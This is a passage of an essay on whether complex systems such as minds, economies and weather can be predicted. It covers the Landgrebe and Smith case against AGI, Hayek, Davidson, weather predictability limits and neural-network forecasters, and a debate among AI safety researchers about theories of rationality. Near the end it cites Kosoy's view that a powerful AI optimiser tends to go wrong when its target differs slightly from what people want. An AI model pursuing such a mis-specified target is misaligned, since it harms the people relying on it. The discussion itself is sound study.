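Landgrebe and Smith expect mathematicians to discover new kinds of model. But they say that a sufficient advance would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that it would never come. Rapaport replies that this is an appeal to authority, and that people before Newton might have said the same about calculus. He also points out that Landgrebe and Smith base their account of complex systems on a textbook by Stefan Thurner, Rudolf Hanel and Peter Klimek, who say that such systems are algorithmic and reject the view that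 they are incomprehensible.

Rapaport is right that the survey isn't a proof, but repeated failure by good mathematicians is evidence that a problem is hard. One new method can overturn such evidence, so it can't show that the problem will never be solved.

### Rough models and new members of a kind

Landgrebe and Smith's second argument, developed mainly in earlier work, is that an AGI would need adequate models of complex systems such as the weather and the stock market, because people cope with these systems and an AGI would have to as well. Jonathan Simon replies that if individuals don't really cope with hurricanes and market crashes, a machine could match them without coping either. If they do cope, he argues, they do it with rough and often mistaken models, so rough models would be enough for a machine too.

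The same issue comes up with self-driving cars. Landgrebe and Smith want the cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, which they think is impossible. Human drivers don't have to meet that standard, and Rapaport asks only whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than they do.

*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) gives a more general argument against rough models, from Paul Cilliers. He says that complexity cannot be compressed, so nothing simpler than the system could be a proper model of it. But *Automating Ambiguity* also lists three models of a human being: a portrait that helps someone remember a friend, a shop mannequin that helps a customer choose clothes, and a pig that helps a biologist study organs. All three leave out nearly everything about a person. Cilliers's claim holds for a model that must leave nothing out, but none of these uses requires such a model.

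Jonathan Simon's strongest point is that an AGI only has to be a new member of the class of systems with human-level intelligence, not a copy of a particular person. Similarly, meteorologists can simulate storms that behave as hurricanes generally do, even though they can't predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land. In the terms of the first section, they have type prediction without full token prediction. Rapaport adds that human intelligence covers a wide range, so a machine need only fall somewhere within it. The book's argument is a stronger objection to the hope of living on as a digital copy, because such a copy has to match one particular brain.

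This reply shows a gap in the argument but, as Jonathan Simon acknowledges, it doesn't show that anyone can build the new member of the class. He also considers that Landgrebe and Smith might fall back on the claim that human intelligence depends on the brain having all seven features, so a machine would need them too. He thinks digital systems can have them. In a neural network, for example, the parameters change throughout training, different layers do different jobs, and training can be chaotic or nearly so. It is less clear what force overlay would mean inside a computer, and he counts it as present only within a simulated world.

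Saba (2022), reviewing *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, finds much of the book convincing but denies that people must model a system before they build it. His example is a LISP program that changes its own behaviour as it runs. A programmer can write and run such a program even though no general method can predict what all such programs will do. Rule 110 is a simpler example, since anyone can write down its eight-entry table without being able to foresee what it will compute.

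Landgrebe and Smith could correctly reply that any program is itself a mathematical model, because it turns inputs into outputs by fixed rules, so Saba goes too far in saying that mathematics cannot model his program. But engineers who train a neural network choose a procedure for adjusting its weights and test the result, without starting from a model of the brain or a forecast of what the network will do. If this can produce general intelligence, the claim that engineers must first predict the brain is false. Landgrebe and Smith reject alternatives to emulation elsewhere in the book, so the dispute is about whether training can produce general intelligence.

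### Conversation with machines

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that how people behave in dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically, so no program can implement such a model. They concluded that AGI is impossible, since it would have to be able to hold a conversation.

In passages of the 2022 book that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith say that every conversation creates its own context, so there is no fixed distribution from which to sample training data. They argue that nobody could collect enough data for a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. They say programs with inadequate models will fail, for example by answering a cry for help with a routine question or by repeatedly missing a pun.

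As a forecast of how machines would behave, this has proved largely wrong. Chatbots in 2026 hold long, unscripted conversations on almost any subject, and they usually explain a pun correctly and recognise an emergency. They still make mistakes, including some that few people would make. Rapaport wrote as early as 2023 that ChatGPT arguably gave responses that suited a conversation as a whole, although he denied that it understood them.

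How these systems work suggests where the argument went wrong. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far. A chatbot uses it to choose a word, adds that word to the text and repeats. The chatbot only has to produce something a competent speaker might say, rather than predict what a particular speaker will say, so this is again a matter of type rather than token. Hardly any new conversation exactly matches one in the training data, but enough of the patterns carry over for it to do this.

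Landgrebe and Smith have not changed their conclusion. In their 2023 reply to Søgaard, they say that machines will never literally understand anything, and will never have a will or consciousness, because mathematics cannot model these either. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) revised and expanded the book for its second edition, but the publisher says its core argument remains the same. *Why machines will still not rule the world* argues that no program can reproduce the behaviour of complex systems, because mathematical models can capture such systems only "partially, approximately, and for limited purposes".

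This defence weakens their case considerably, because if a partial emulation can converse about nearly anything, the impossibility of a complete one matters much less in practice. They also wrote in 2022 that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI. To deny that AGI has arrived or soon will, they therefore have to say that chatbots haven't mastered language. They can point to the remaining mistakes, which may become rarer, or argue that chatbots lack real understanding. But someone could accept that chatbots understand nothing and still expect them to do most of what people do with words.

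Their argument about change is stronger. Language and the world it describes keep changing, so a model trained on last year's text has no information about this year's events until someone retrains it or gives it newer text. Saba, explaining their view, describes a worse case, in which an accurate model can become inaccurate because people use it. Self-driving cars learn from data about roads on which people drive. If enough of the cars join the traffic, other drivers and the cars themselves will behave differently, and the old data will no longer describe the roads.

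### Wimsatt's causal thickets

In *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, Wimsatt (1994) asks why nature has levels at all and why they become less orderly in living things, minds and societies, but he doesn't claim that anything is impossible to model.

He uses "level of organisation" to mean a family of things, usually of similar size, that interact mainly with one another, so that people can explain most of what happens to them without looking at higher or lower levels. Regularities are found at these levels. Groups formed by a tidier scheme, such as putting particles in pairs, the pairs in fours, the fours in eights and so on, correspond to little in nature. Large organisms, for instance, show no tendency to have a number of cells that is a power of two.

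Size does much to determine how a thing interacts with its surroundings. A speck of dust and a bacterium have little in common besides size, but water molecules jostle both in the same way. Wimsatt also gives a test for which of two things is at the higher level. X is higher than Y if X responds to Y only as part of an average, while Y has to respond to X as an individual. A company may treat a customer as a typical member of some group, while the customer has to deal with that particular company and its rules.

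Levels blur when events at one have effects at another. One of Wimsatt's examples is the HP-41C, a programmable calculator from around 1980. Its designers meant users to work only with the keyboard functions and a limited part of the memory, but a bug in some early machines let users create unintended instructions. With these they could control individual elements of the display and crash the machine in new ways. Until someone found the bug, a person could predict the calculator's behaviour from its manual. Afterwards, some of that behaviour depended on hardware details that the manual left out.

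Living things seek out such connections because they are useful. The human eye can detect a single photon, and Wimsatt estimates that about ten are needed to carry information, so a microscopic event can make a person run. Natural selection also favours prey that are hard to predict and predators that are good at predicting them. Wimsatt thinks this contest is the main reason biological regularities depend so much on context. People compete in the same way in markets and wars.

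Wimsatt says that as connections multiply, levels give way to what he calls perspectives. Anatomy, physiology and genetics are three perspectives on an organism, and each divides it into different parts. Some problems can be solved within one perspective, but others need two or three. Perspectives cannot be ranked from low to high, because it makes no sense to ask whether anatomical features consist of physiological processes or the other way round.

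When most problems need several perspectives at once, even the boundaries between perspectives break down. Wimsatt calls the result a causal thicket. For example, a nurse's insomnia may depend on her hormones, debts, marriage and hospital's shift system, each of which affects the others. A doctor, an economist and a sociologist could each claim the problem, but would disagree about what its parts are. Wimsatt thinks that neurophysiology, psychology and social life are "mostly thickets", with patches orderly enough to treat as levels or perspectives.

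He supports this classification with examples and general reasons, but he doesn't measure how tangled any system is. He says that thickets should produce unusually many disputes about methods and definitions. The social sciences have plenty of these disputes, but political disagreement and poor data could also explain them.

If he is right, Herbert Simon's near-decomposability fails for much of psychology and social life, because the links between groups of parts are not weak there. But a lack of natural boundaries doesn't rule out good summaries. The four-cubicle building from the second section would no longer have two distinct rooms if heat passed between the rooms as easily as between the cubicles inside them, so that the two entries of 0.02 became 0.30. If the left half starts at 20 degrees and the right half at 10, the earlier kind of aggregate model, which assumes an even temperature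 within each half, predicts a gap of 1.7 degrees after five steps, but the true gap is 3.2. Someone who watched the gap for a few steps would see it shrink by about 17.6% a step, and applying that rate to the gap after the first step also gives 3.2 degrees at the fifth. The two averages therefore remain a good summary, although they no longer correspond to any real division. Heat flow is far simpler than social life, so this example doesn't show that such summaries exist for a typical thicket.

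### Hayek on patterns and particulars

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought social scientists could predict a good deal, but only in a limited way. In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), he measures the complexity of a pattern by the smallest number of elements that can display it. Physicists can often find interesting patterns with only a few variables. The patterns that interest a biologist or an economist need many, and nobody can find out all their values. So a theorist can predict what kind of pattern will appear, but not the particular events that will make it up.

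His main example is the theory of evolution, which rules out some outcomes even though it can't predict which species will exist in a million years. If horses began to give birth to foals with wings, or if cutting a paw off each generation of dogs led to puppies born without it, that would be evidence against the theory. A pattern prediction can therefore be tested, though it is less specific than a forecast of particular events and harder to refute.

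According to Hayek, economic theory works in the same way. Its equations describe how prices and quantities depend on one another, but Vilfredo Pareto, who helped to develop them, wrote that their purpose was not to calculate actual prices. An economist who knows only that customers want more and bakers offer less at a lower price can predict that capping the price of bread below its market level will cause a shortage, but not how large the shortage will be. Suppose that bread costs 30 cents a loaf in two cities, that bakers in each sell 40,000 loaves a day, and that both governments then cap the price at 20 cents. In one city, each cent off the price adds 2,000 loaves to demand and takes 1,000 from supply, so customers want 60,000 loaves, bakers offer 30,000, and the shortage is 30,000. In the other city, each cent adds only 500 to demand and takes 200 from supply, so the shortage is 7,000.

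The forecast of a shortage is a coarse token prediction, because it is about one particular city, so this isn't quite the distinction between type and token prediction. A forecast can also fall between a bare pattern and an exact figure. If surveys suggested that the true responses lay between those of the two cities, the economist could forecast a shortage of 7,000 to 30,000 loaves, and better surveys might narrow the range. Hayek accepted that explanation comes in degrees, but he doubted that economists could narrow such ranges far, since the relevant facts are scattered among millions of people and change all the time. That is an empirical claim, and the forecasting record, covered in a later section, is a better test of it than any general argument.

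Hayek also doubted that statistics would help, because he thought it deals with large numbers by treating individuals as interchangeable and ignoring how they are connected. He remarked that nobody would expect it to reveal the structure of an organic molecule. His objection is fair for simple averages but not for all later statistical methods. Neural networks now predict the folded shapes of many proteins from patterns in data on known proteins.

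In *The Sensory Order* (1952), Hayek applied a similar limit to minds. He argued that any device that classifies things must be more complex than the things it classifies, so no brain could fully explain itself, though it might grasp the principle on which it works. Even if the premise is true, it limits only what a single brain can hold in full detail. Scientists divide the work among many brains and machines, and a rough model doesn't have to be as complex as the brain it describes.

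### Davidson on strict laws

The philosopher Donald Davidson argues in *Mental Events* (1970) that no strict laws connect the mental and the physical. A strict law has no exceptions or qualifications such as "other things being equal". Davidson starts from three claims that seem to conflict. The first is that mental events cause physical ones, as when a woman's decision to wave makes her arm go up. The second is that whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two. The third is that there are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events.

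Davidson's solution is that laws apply to events under particular descriptions. Some strict law covers the decision and the movement of the arm, but it can't mention decisions, so it must describe both in physical terms. The decision therefore has a physical description, which makes it a physical event. Davidson calls this view anomalous monism. It is monism because every such mental event is also a physical event, and anomalous because no strict law covers the event under its mental description.

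Davidson's argument against strict laws depends on how people attribute beliefs. Suppose that neuroscientists have found a pattern of brain activity in everyone who believes that it is about to rain, and never in anyone else. They then find it in a man who says that the day will be dry, leaves his umbrella at home and sets out a picnic. To make sense of him as a person, they have to fit his beliefs together with his words, actions and desires, and by that standard he believes that it will stay dry, despite the pattern in his brain. Davidson holds that this demand for coherence applies to every attribution of belief and has no counterpart in physics. A law that tied beliefs to brain states without exception would require the physical evidence and the demand for coherence always to support the same attribution, and nothing guarantees that they will.

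Even if this argument succeeds, it doesn't rule out approximate laws. Davidson accepts that people know many rough generalisations about the mind that are often reliable. If the neuroscientists' pattern identified a belief in rain correctly 99 times in 100, that would be consistent with his argument. In the terms of the first section, he denies that the error ε between the mental and physical descriptions can be guaranteed to be zero, but gives no reason to think it must be large.

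He does suggest a limit on how far psychologists can refine their generalisations. They can add exceptions and qualifications, but he thinks that to make a generalisation about the mind exact, they would eventually have to replace the vocabulary of beliefs and desires with that of physics. The approximations could still continue at lower levels, in physical terms, and predict the man's words and movements more and more accurately. They might not settle every question about what the man believes, because two interpreters could agree on everything he will ever say and do and still describe his beliefs differently. This is close to the view that compares descriptions of a person's values to fractions that approximate pi, except that there may be no exact fact about the man's beliefs for the descriptions to approach.

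Wimsatt thinks Davidson was "too parochial" in treating the lack of strict laws as a special feature of minds. He says that generalisations at any level have exceptions when viewed from the level below, and that this is as true of chemical bonds and quantum mechanics as of thoughts and neurons. If so, the lack of strict laws doesn't prevent accurate approximation, since chemists calculate the properties of small molecules from quantum mechanics very precisely. Neuroscientists have to find out by experiment whether they can come anywhere near that accuracy with beliefs.

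## Whether finer detail keeps improving a prediction

Most people on both sides of the debate accept that complex systems can be roughly predicted, but they disagree about whether adding detail keeps improving the predictions. Weather is the best test case because meteorologists know the main equations, have calculated how much forecasts should improve with finer observations, and check their forecasts every day.

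### When errors grow at a constant rate

In an ordinary chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. A forecast that starts with an error δ has an error of about δ·exp(λt) after time t, where λ measures how fast nearby states separate. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the prediction horizon (how far ahead the forecast stays useful) is

T = ln(Δ/δ) / λ.

Making the initial error δ ten times smaller extends the prediction horizon by ln(10)/λ, however small δ already is. Here λ is the exponential growth rate of the error. If errors double every three days, λ is about 0.23 per day, so each tenfold reduction in δ adds about ten days.

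Chaos of this kind sets no limit on how far ahead a forecast can reach, although Landgrebe and Smith count chaos among the features that stop people modelling a system. A long forecast does, however, need very accurate starting measurements. In this example, a hundred-day forecast needs a starting error ten billion times smaller than the error the forecaster can tolerate. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, notes that the three-variable model of chaos that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 behaves this way.

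### When smaller errors grow faster

The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, and errors in the small ones grow faster. According to Palmer, Lorenz noted that errors in forecasts of low-pressure systems double about every three days, errors in individual clouds double sooner, and errors in the eddies inside clouds sooner still. Lorenz (1969) proposed in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* that in some fluids with motions of many sizes, two almost identical states become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

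The argument starts from the fluid's energy spectrum, E(k), which gives the kinetic energy in eddies of each size. The wavenumber k is inversely proportional to size, so small eddies have a large k. Suppose that the spectrum is E(k) = A·k⁻ⁿ. Ignoring constant factors, the horizon follows in three steps:

1. Eddies with wavenumbers near k have energy of about k·E(k), so their typical speed v is the square root of that.
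2. An eddy's turnover time τ is the time it takes to move across its own width, or 1/(kv). Substituting for v gives τ = A^(−1/2)·k^((n−3)/2), the formula in *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024).
3. An error in eddies of one size takes about one turnover time to spoil the forecast for eddies twice as large. The horizon for the largest eddies is therefore the sum of the turnover times at every size an error has to pass through.

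Three-dimensional turbulence has n = 5/3, which makes the turnover time proportional to size to the power 2/3. An eddy half as wide turns over in 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, of the time. Each time forecasters halve the smallest size they can observe, they therefore gain 0.63 times as much as they did from the previous halving. If the first term is τ₀, the total is

τ₀(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ₀/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ₀.

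If n = 3, eddies of every size have the same turnover time, so every halving adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. The table compares the two cases for a first term of five days.

| Halvings of the smallest observed size | Horizon with a −5/3 spectrum | Horizon with a −3 spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 days | 5 days |
| 1 | 8.1 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 10.1 days | 15 days |
| 3 | 11.4 days | 20 days |
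| 5 | 12.7 days | 30 days |
| 10 | 13.4 days | 55 days |
| more and more | approaches 13.5 days | no limit |

In *Predictability in the large*, Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues express the same result in terms of the size of the error. They find that in three-dimensional turbulence, an error's growth rate is inversely proportional to the square of its size. An error half as large therefore grows four times as fast, so each halving of the error extends the prediction by only a quarter as much time as the previous halving did.

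*The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) uses its title as the name for this finite limit, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid motion strictly imply the limit. In real air, viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre, so the series has a last term and ordinary chaos takes over below that size. But this hardly helps a forecaster. If an eddy 1,000 km wide takes five days to turn over and the 2/3 law holds all the way down, a millimetre eddy takes under half a second. Each further tenfold gain in accuracy then adds about a second to the forecast, so adding a day would take tens of thousands of such gains.

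Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, argue that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules destroys such a small disturbance. Errors about clouds are still enough to produce the limit on forecasts.

### The limit for the real atmosphere

A more serious objection concerns the slope of the spectrum. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, critics mainly object that Lorenz emphasised a slope of −5/3 for large weather systems, where theory and observation support −3. The paper applies an extended version of his model to one flow with each slope, and finds that predictability is unlimited with −3 and limited with −5/3. The atmosphere seems to combine the two, with a steep spectrum at large scales and a shallower one at small scales. If so, better observations should improve forecasts steadily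 at first and then less and less.

More precise starting data extends the forecasts of ICON, a physics-based weather model, only up to a limit. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran ICON from groups of slightly different starting states, with differences ranging from today's uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere down to a thousandth of it. Until the uncertainty fell to about 10% of today's level, each cut of the same proportion extended the forecast horizon by the same amount of time. Further cuts added less and less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

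That figure depends on the threshold for a useless forecast, which Selz and Craig set at a quarter of the largest spread the forecasts reach, a choice they concede is arbitrary. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) lists results from studies that use other measures. In one, the limit in the middle latitudes is about 15 days if forecasters cut the current starting error tenfold. Detailed simulations give 17 days there and over 20 in the tropics, and averages over many forecasts retain some skill for about 23 days.

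Forecasters haven't yet reached these limits. *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (Lorenz, 1982) compared forecasts that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had made for the same day at different ranges. Lorenz used the growing gap between these forecasts to measure how fast small errors spread, and compared forecasts with the actual weather to measure how much skill forecasters already had. He concluded that ten-day forecasts as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time appeared possible. By a common rule of thumb, forecasts have since gained about one day of useful range per decade.

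Further gains from finer grids take far more computing. For one experiment, Selz and Craig (2023) used 2,900 hours of processor time with grid points 20 km apart and 1.3 million hours with points 2.5 km apart. Finer detail about individual clouds may also help a forecast less than a more accurate picture of the large-scale weather. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors at the largest scales dominated in forecasts of two winter storms, and they suggest that such errors may often limit even regional forecasts.

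### Forecasts by neural networks

Neural networks have recently reopened the question of the limit. A typical one takes the state of the global atmosphere, outputs the state 6 or 24 hours later, and then uses its own output as the next input. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data would take 10³⁰ years of records, assuming forecasters searched them for a day closely resembling today. The networks typically learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather, and they now beat the best physics-based models on many measures.

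In 2023, Selz and Craig compared ICON with a network called Pangu-Weather. They started each model from several states that differed by only a thousandth of today's uncertainty about initial conditions. In ICON, the differences grew rapidly within hours. In Pangu-Weather, they grew hardly faster than large differences do, and after three days their energy was about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. Selz and Craig treat this slow growth as an error in the network. If the atmosphere behaved this way, better observations could extend forecasts indefinitely.

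Vonich and Hakim think the networks may be right. They used GraphCast, another network, to run forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of cases with longer adjustment, forecasts stayed useful by a standard measure for 27.5 days, and a statistically detectable advantage lasted 33 days. They argue that if small errors limited forecasts to two weeks, no starting state should do this well.

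A simple example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose a rule starts with a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, and at each step doubles it, drops the whole-number part, and reports the first digit after the point. Someone who already has a record of 30 coin tosses can choose a starting number whose digits encode them, and the rule will then "predict" all 30. The tosses are still unpredictable, because choosing the number required knowing them. Vonich and Hakim had less freedom. They adjusted about 1.6% as many numbers as they were trying to match, although weather at neighbouring times and places is so similar that this figure understates their freedom. They also found that fitting longer periods required ever finer adjustments, as matching more tosses would.

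Vonich and Hakim's check suggests that the adjustments partly compensate for faults in GraphCast. When they gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of the corrections look real, however. On average they strengthen the circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics, which other evidence suggests is too weak in the reconstructed weather data. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) uses a stricter method, in which changes to GraphCast's starting state are kept only if they pass a check with Pangu-Weather. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that nobody can yet find the best starting state before the weather happens.

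Selz and Craig (2026) tested six networks and found that none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. GraphCast and a few others seemed to have a predictability limit, at around 15 to 17 days in the clearest cases, but it came from rounding errors and other numerical noise. For two of the networks, the noise vanished when Selz and Craig switched from graphics processors to ordinary ones. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports tests of four newer networks and also concludes that such models need better physical constraints.

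Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer the best explanation so far. They used a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables, representing large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design on records that varied in completeness. The networks with the most complete data developed something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals. A network trained without the fast variables can still learn their average effect, and it avoids their rapidly growing errors.

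The group found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0. Part of that loss may occur because the 1-hour version feeds its own errors back into itself 24 times a day. But in the toy atmosphere, networks given only the slow variables still lacked the butterfly effect at the shortest step, so frequent steps alone don't produce it.

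The group also trained networks to work out past weather from present weather. This should be practically impossible, because friction erases traces of the past, yet one network gave useful results up to 6.5 days back. The networks have evidently learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, so they are weak evidence about how far ahead real weather can be predicted. They are still good evidence that an imperfect model can forecast large-scale weather better when it leaves out small-scale detail.

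### Why climate is predictable when weather isn't

We can't predict whether it will rain in Chicago on a particular day next July, but we know that July will be warmer than January. Teaching slides from Colorado State University compare this to the air around an aircraft wing. Engineers can predict the statistics of the flow well enough to build working aircraft, even though they can't predict the individual eddies.

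A weather forecast depends on the starting state, and chaos makes that information useless within weeks. Climate statistics depend mainly on lasting influences, such as sunlight, greenhouse gases and the slow-moving ocean. Averaging also removes much of the chaotic variation. Suppose July temperatures in a city typically vary by 4 degrees around their average, and temperatures five days apart are nearly independent. A month then contains about six independent readings, so its average varies by about 1.6 degrees. The average of 30 Julys varies by only 0.3 degrees, so a lasting warming of one degree would be obvious over decades, though hard to see in any single day.

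Some useful forecasts fall between tomorrow's rain and the climate. ECMWF has issued seasonal forecasts since 1997 and monthly ones since 2004, and reports skill well beyond two weeks at suitably chosen scales. The Colorado slides give rough prediction horizons of ten minutes for an eddy near the ground, an hour for a thundercloud, three days for a cyclone and 100 days for El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. How far ahead the atmosphere is predictable therefore depends on which macro-variable is being predicted.

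Small-scale detail still matters to climate. A climate modeller needs to know how clouds as a group reflect sunlight and respond to warming, but not where each cloud will be in 2060. Palmer says many climate models use fixed formulas to represent processes too small to simulate directly, and that this contributes to the models' long-term errors. He recommends adding random variation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that the coarse data that helps a network forecast next week's weather may leave out processes that determine how the climate responds to change.

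### What may not carry over to minds and societies

Lorenz's series converges because smaller eddies turn over faster by a fixed ratio. Nobody has established a comparable law for neurons, people and institutions. A person decides faster than a parliament, but that doesn't show that each finer level of social detail adds a constant fraction of what the previous level added. So neither the limit on weather forecasts nor the steady gains in the −3 case is evidence for or against a similar limit in economies.

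Errors in a weather forecast usually spread from each size of eddy to the next, but effects in a society can skip the levels in between. *Against butterfly effect*, a forum post, gives the example of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, whose murder in 1914 made it more likely that New Zealand would be at war in 1917. The murder had such large effects because he was heir to a throne, so an observer could have known in advance that his life mattered more than most. A few well-chosen details may therefore improve a social forecast a great deal, whereas nobody can pick out the gust that will matter most to next month's weather.

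Stable long-run averages, like those that describe a climate, may also be harder to find for societies. They work for the atmosphere because its long-run statistics depend little on its starting state. Societies may instead be non-ergodic, like the bag of trick coins in the previous section.

The weather calculations put all the uncertainty in the starting state, but many systems also receive new shocks from outside. *Prediction* (Sornette and Osorio, 2010) begins with a model in which each value of a quantity is a fixed share of the last value plus a random shock. If an economy's growth keeps 80% of its departure from the average each quarter, only 41% of today's departure remains after a year. The rest of next year's departure will come from shocks that haven't happened yet, so measuring today's economy ten times more accurately would barely improve the forecast. More detail would help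 only if it revealed where the shocks come from.

People, unlike clouds, can also react to a forecast, so a warning that a bank will fail may cause the failure. Meteorologists can test every change to a model against thousands of past days, while economists have only a few dozen recessions in any one country to test whether added detail helped.

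## Whether a theory of minds can support further levels of theory

Some AI safety researchers have argued about whether a rough theory of minds can support further theories. Engineers routinely build in layers like this. A web developer relies on a programming language, which relies on an operating system, which relies on circuits that the developer may not understand. If a theory of minds were as dependable as one of these layers, people could reason from it through many steps, perhaps as far as the design of a safe AI system. If it were only roughly right, its errors might grow at each step.

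### Momentum or fitness

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, started the argument in 2018 with his essay *Realism about Rationality*. He asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like biological fitness. Physicists define momentum as mass times velocity and can prove things about it. If a 2 kg cart moving at 3 metres per second hits a stationary 1 kg cart and sticks to it, the pair moves off at 2 metres per second, whatever the carts are made of. Fitness, roughly the number of descendants an organism can expect, matters just as much to biologists, but they can't calculate it from a short list of traits because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings.

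Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, because human minds, animal minds and neural networks are all messy. He called the opposite outlook "realism about rationality". It makes it natural to expect a simple, powerful theory of intelligence and an ideal way to make decisions.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that messy examples can still have a simple general theory. Planetary physics is fairly simple and describes what kinds of continent are possible, though nobody expects a short equation for the coastline of Africa. In her view, a human mind is like Africa, one case among countless possible ones, and a theory of intelligence would cover them all. Later in their discussion, Ngo objected that most human reasoning is unlike mathematics, since people draw loose links between vague concepts in ways nobody can yet formalise. Kosoy answered that a learning algorithm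 can have an exact mathematical description that appears nowhere in what it learns. That is a good answer, but Ngo also worried that a theory covering every possible mind might yield only claims like "agents with more computing power do better".

Fitness turned out to be an awkward example. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, pointed to the Price equation. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average over one generation equals the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. Suppose half the birds on an island have 10 mm beaks and leave one chick each, the other half have 12 mm beaks and leave three each, and each chick has one parent and inherits its beak exactly. The covariance is 1 and average fitness is 2, so the average beak grows by 0.5 mm, from 11 to 11.5. The equation is exact, but it isn't a closed level, because somebody has to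 count the chicks first, and a drought may change next year's count.

Abram Demski worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was looking for a mathematical theory of rational agents. He agreed that rationality is closer to fitness than to momentum, but didn't think this counted against MIRI's work. He argued that biologists should want a theory of evolution even if nobody can write down an organism's fitness, and he wanted the equivalent for agents. Filan later concluded that the participants had partly talked past one another. Demski took the pessimistic view to be that a theory of rationality would be about as exact as population genetics, while Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher on the sceptical side, took it to be that such a theory would be about as exact as the theory of liberalism.

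Ngo then narrowed his doubt to the perfect rationality that MIRI seemed to be studying. He suspected that it makes little sense, just as "perfect fitness" makes little sense even though biologists can compare the fitness of two organisms. Demski replied that much of this research was about agents with limited computing power, though he conceded that it started from the ideal and tried to make it more realistic. As in the earlier dispute about infinite magnets, the ideal is a useful model if real cases come close to it, and nobody has shown whether very capable real agents behave almost like an ideal agent.

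### Shah's argument

Shah asked how much anyone could build on a theory of rationality. People make complicated things by stacking abstractions, and he argued that this works only if they can mostly ignore the layers below. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can assume that the result is the sum. In C, the result may be too large for the space the computer has set aside for it, so the programmer has to keep the lower level in mind. Programmers call such an abstraction leaky. Leaks cause even more trouble in a large team, because everyone has to warn everyone else about them.

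*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the dispute, reconstructs his case from three premises:

1. It is very hard to use a relatively imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
2. Real AGI systems are two or more levels above mathematical theories of rationality.
3. Those theories will always be relatively imprecise.

Doctors can conclude from the theory of evolution that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. Shah counted this as one level up, because the conclusion can be explained in the theory's own terms. A search engine is many levels above logic gates. Engineers could not have built one without gates, but nobody could sensibly explain how it works in terms of gates alone. Shah thought MIRI's theories would have to reach AGI by way of machine learning, which is at least one level too many. He held these views with "weak confidence".

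Filan challenged the first premise. He argued that business schools teach rough theories of management, and recalled evidence that management advice makes firms in developing countries more productive. He also cited the founders of the United States, who built a government on a rough theory of liberty. Shah agreed that these theories were worth having, but said that firms and governments are only one level above them. This reply is reasonable, but it depends heavily on how levels are counted, and nobody in the exchange gave a rule for counting them.

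Demski replied that people do build on fitness. Kin selection theory, for instance, uses it to explain why animals help their relatives. He also argued that high confidence doesn't require an accurate model of everything. Computer security experts prefer an argument with a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, to a detailed model of every attacker. Shah answered that the assumptions have to be about the system people build, and that a theory of rationality is too far from such systems for anyone to be sure of those assumptions. Demski accepted that they disagreed about whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to support further levels of theory.

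Kosoy thought a theory of minds could support further levels of theory, and that AI safety needs such a theory. The kind of theory needed depends on the danger. Engineers need mechanics if they are worried that an aircraft will break up, and electromagnetism if they are worried about lightning. Kosoy traced the danger from AI to a very general problem, which is that a powerful optimiser tends to go wrong when its target differs slightly from what people want, so she expected the most abstract theory to matter most. Her best precedent is cryptography, where researchers now derive the security of many protocols from a few well-tested conjectures.

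The pseudorandom functions described earlier show how cryptographers keep errors under control. When an attacker tries to tell the function from a random table, her edge over guessing is at most her edge against the underlying generator multiplied by the number of times the device uses the generator. If her edge against the generator is one in 10³⁰ and the device uses it a trillion times, her edge against the function is at most one in 10¹⁸.

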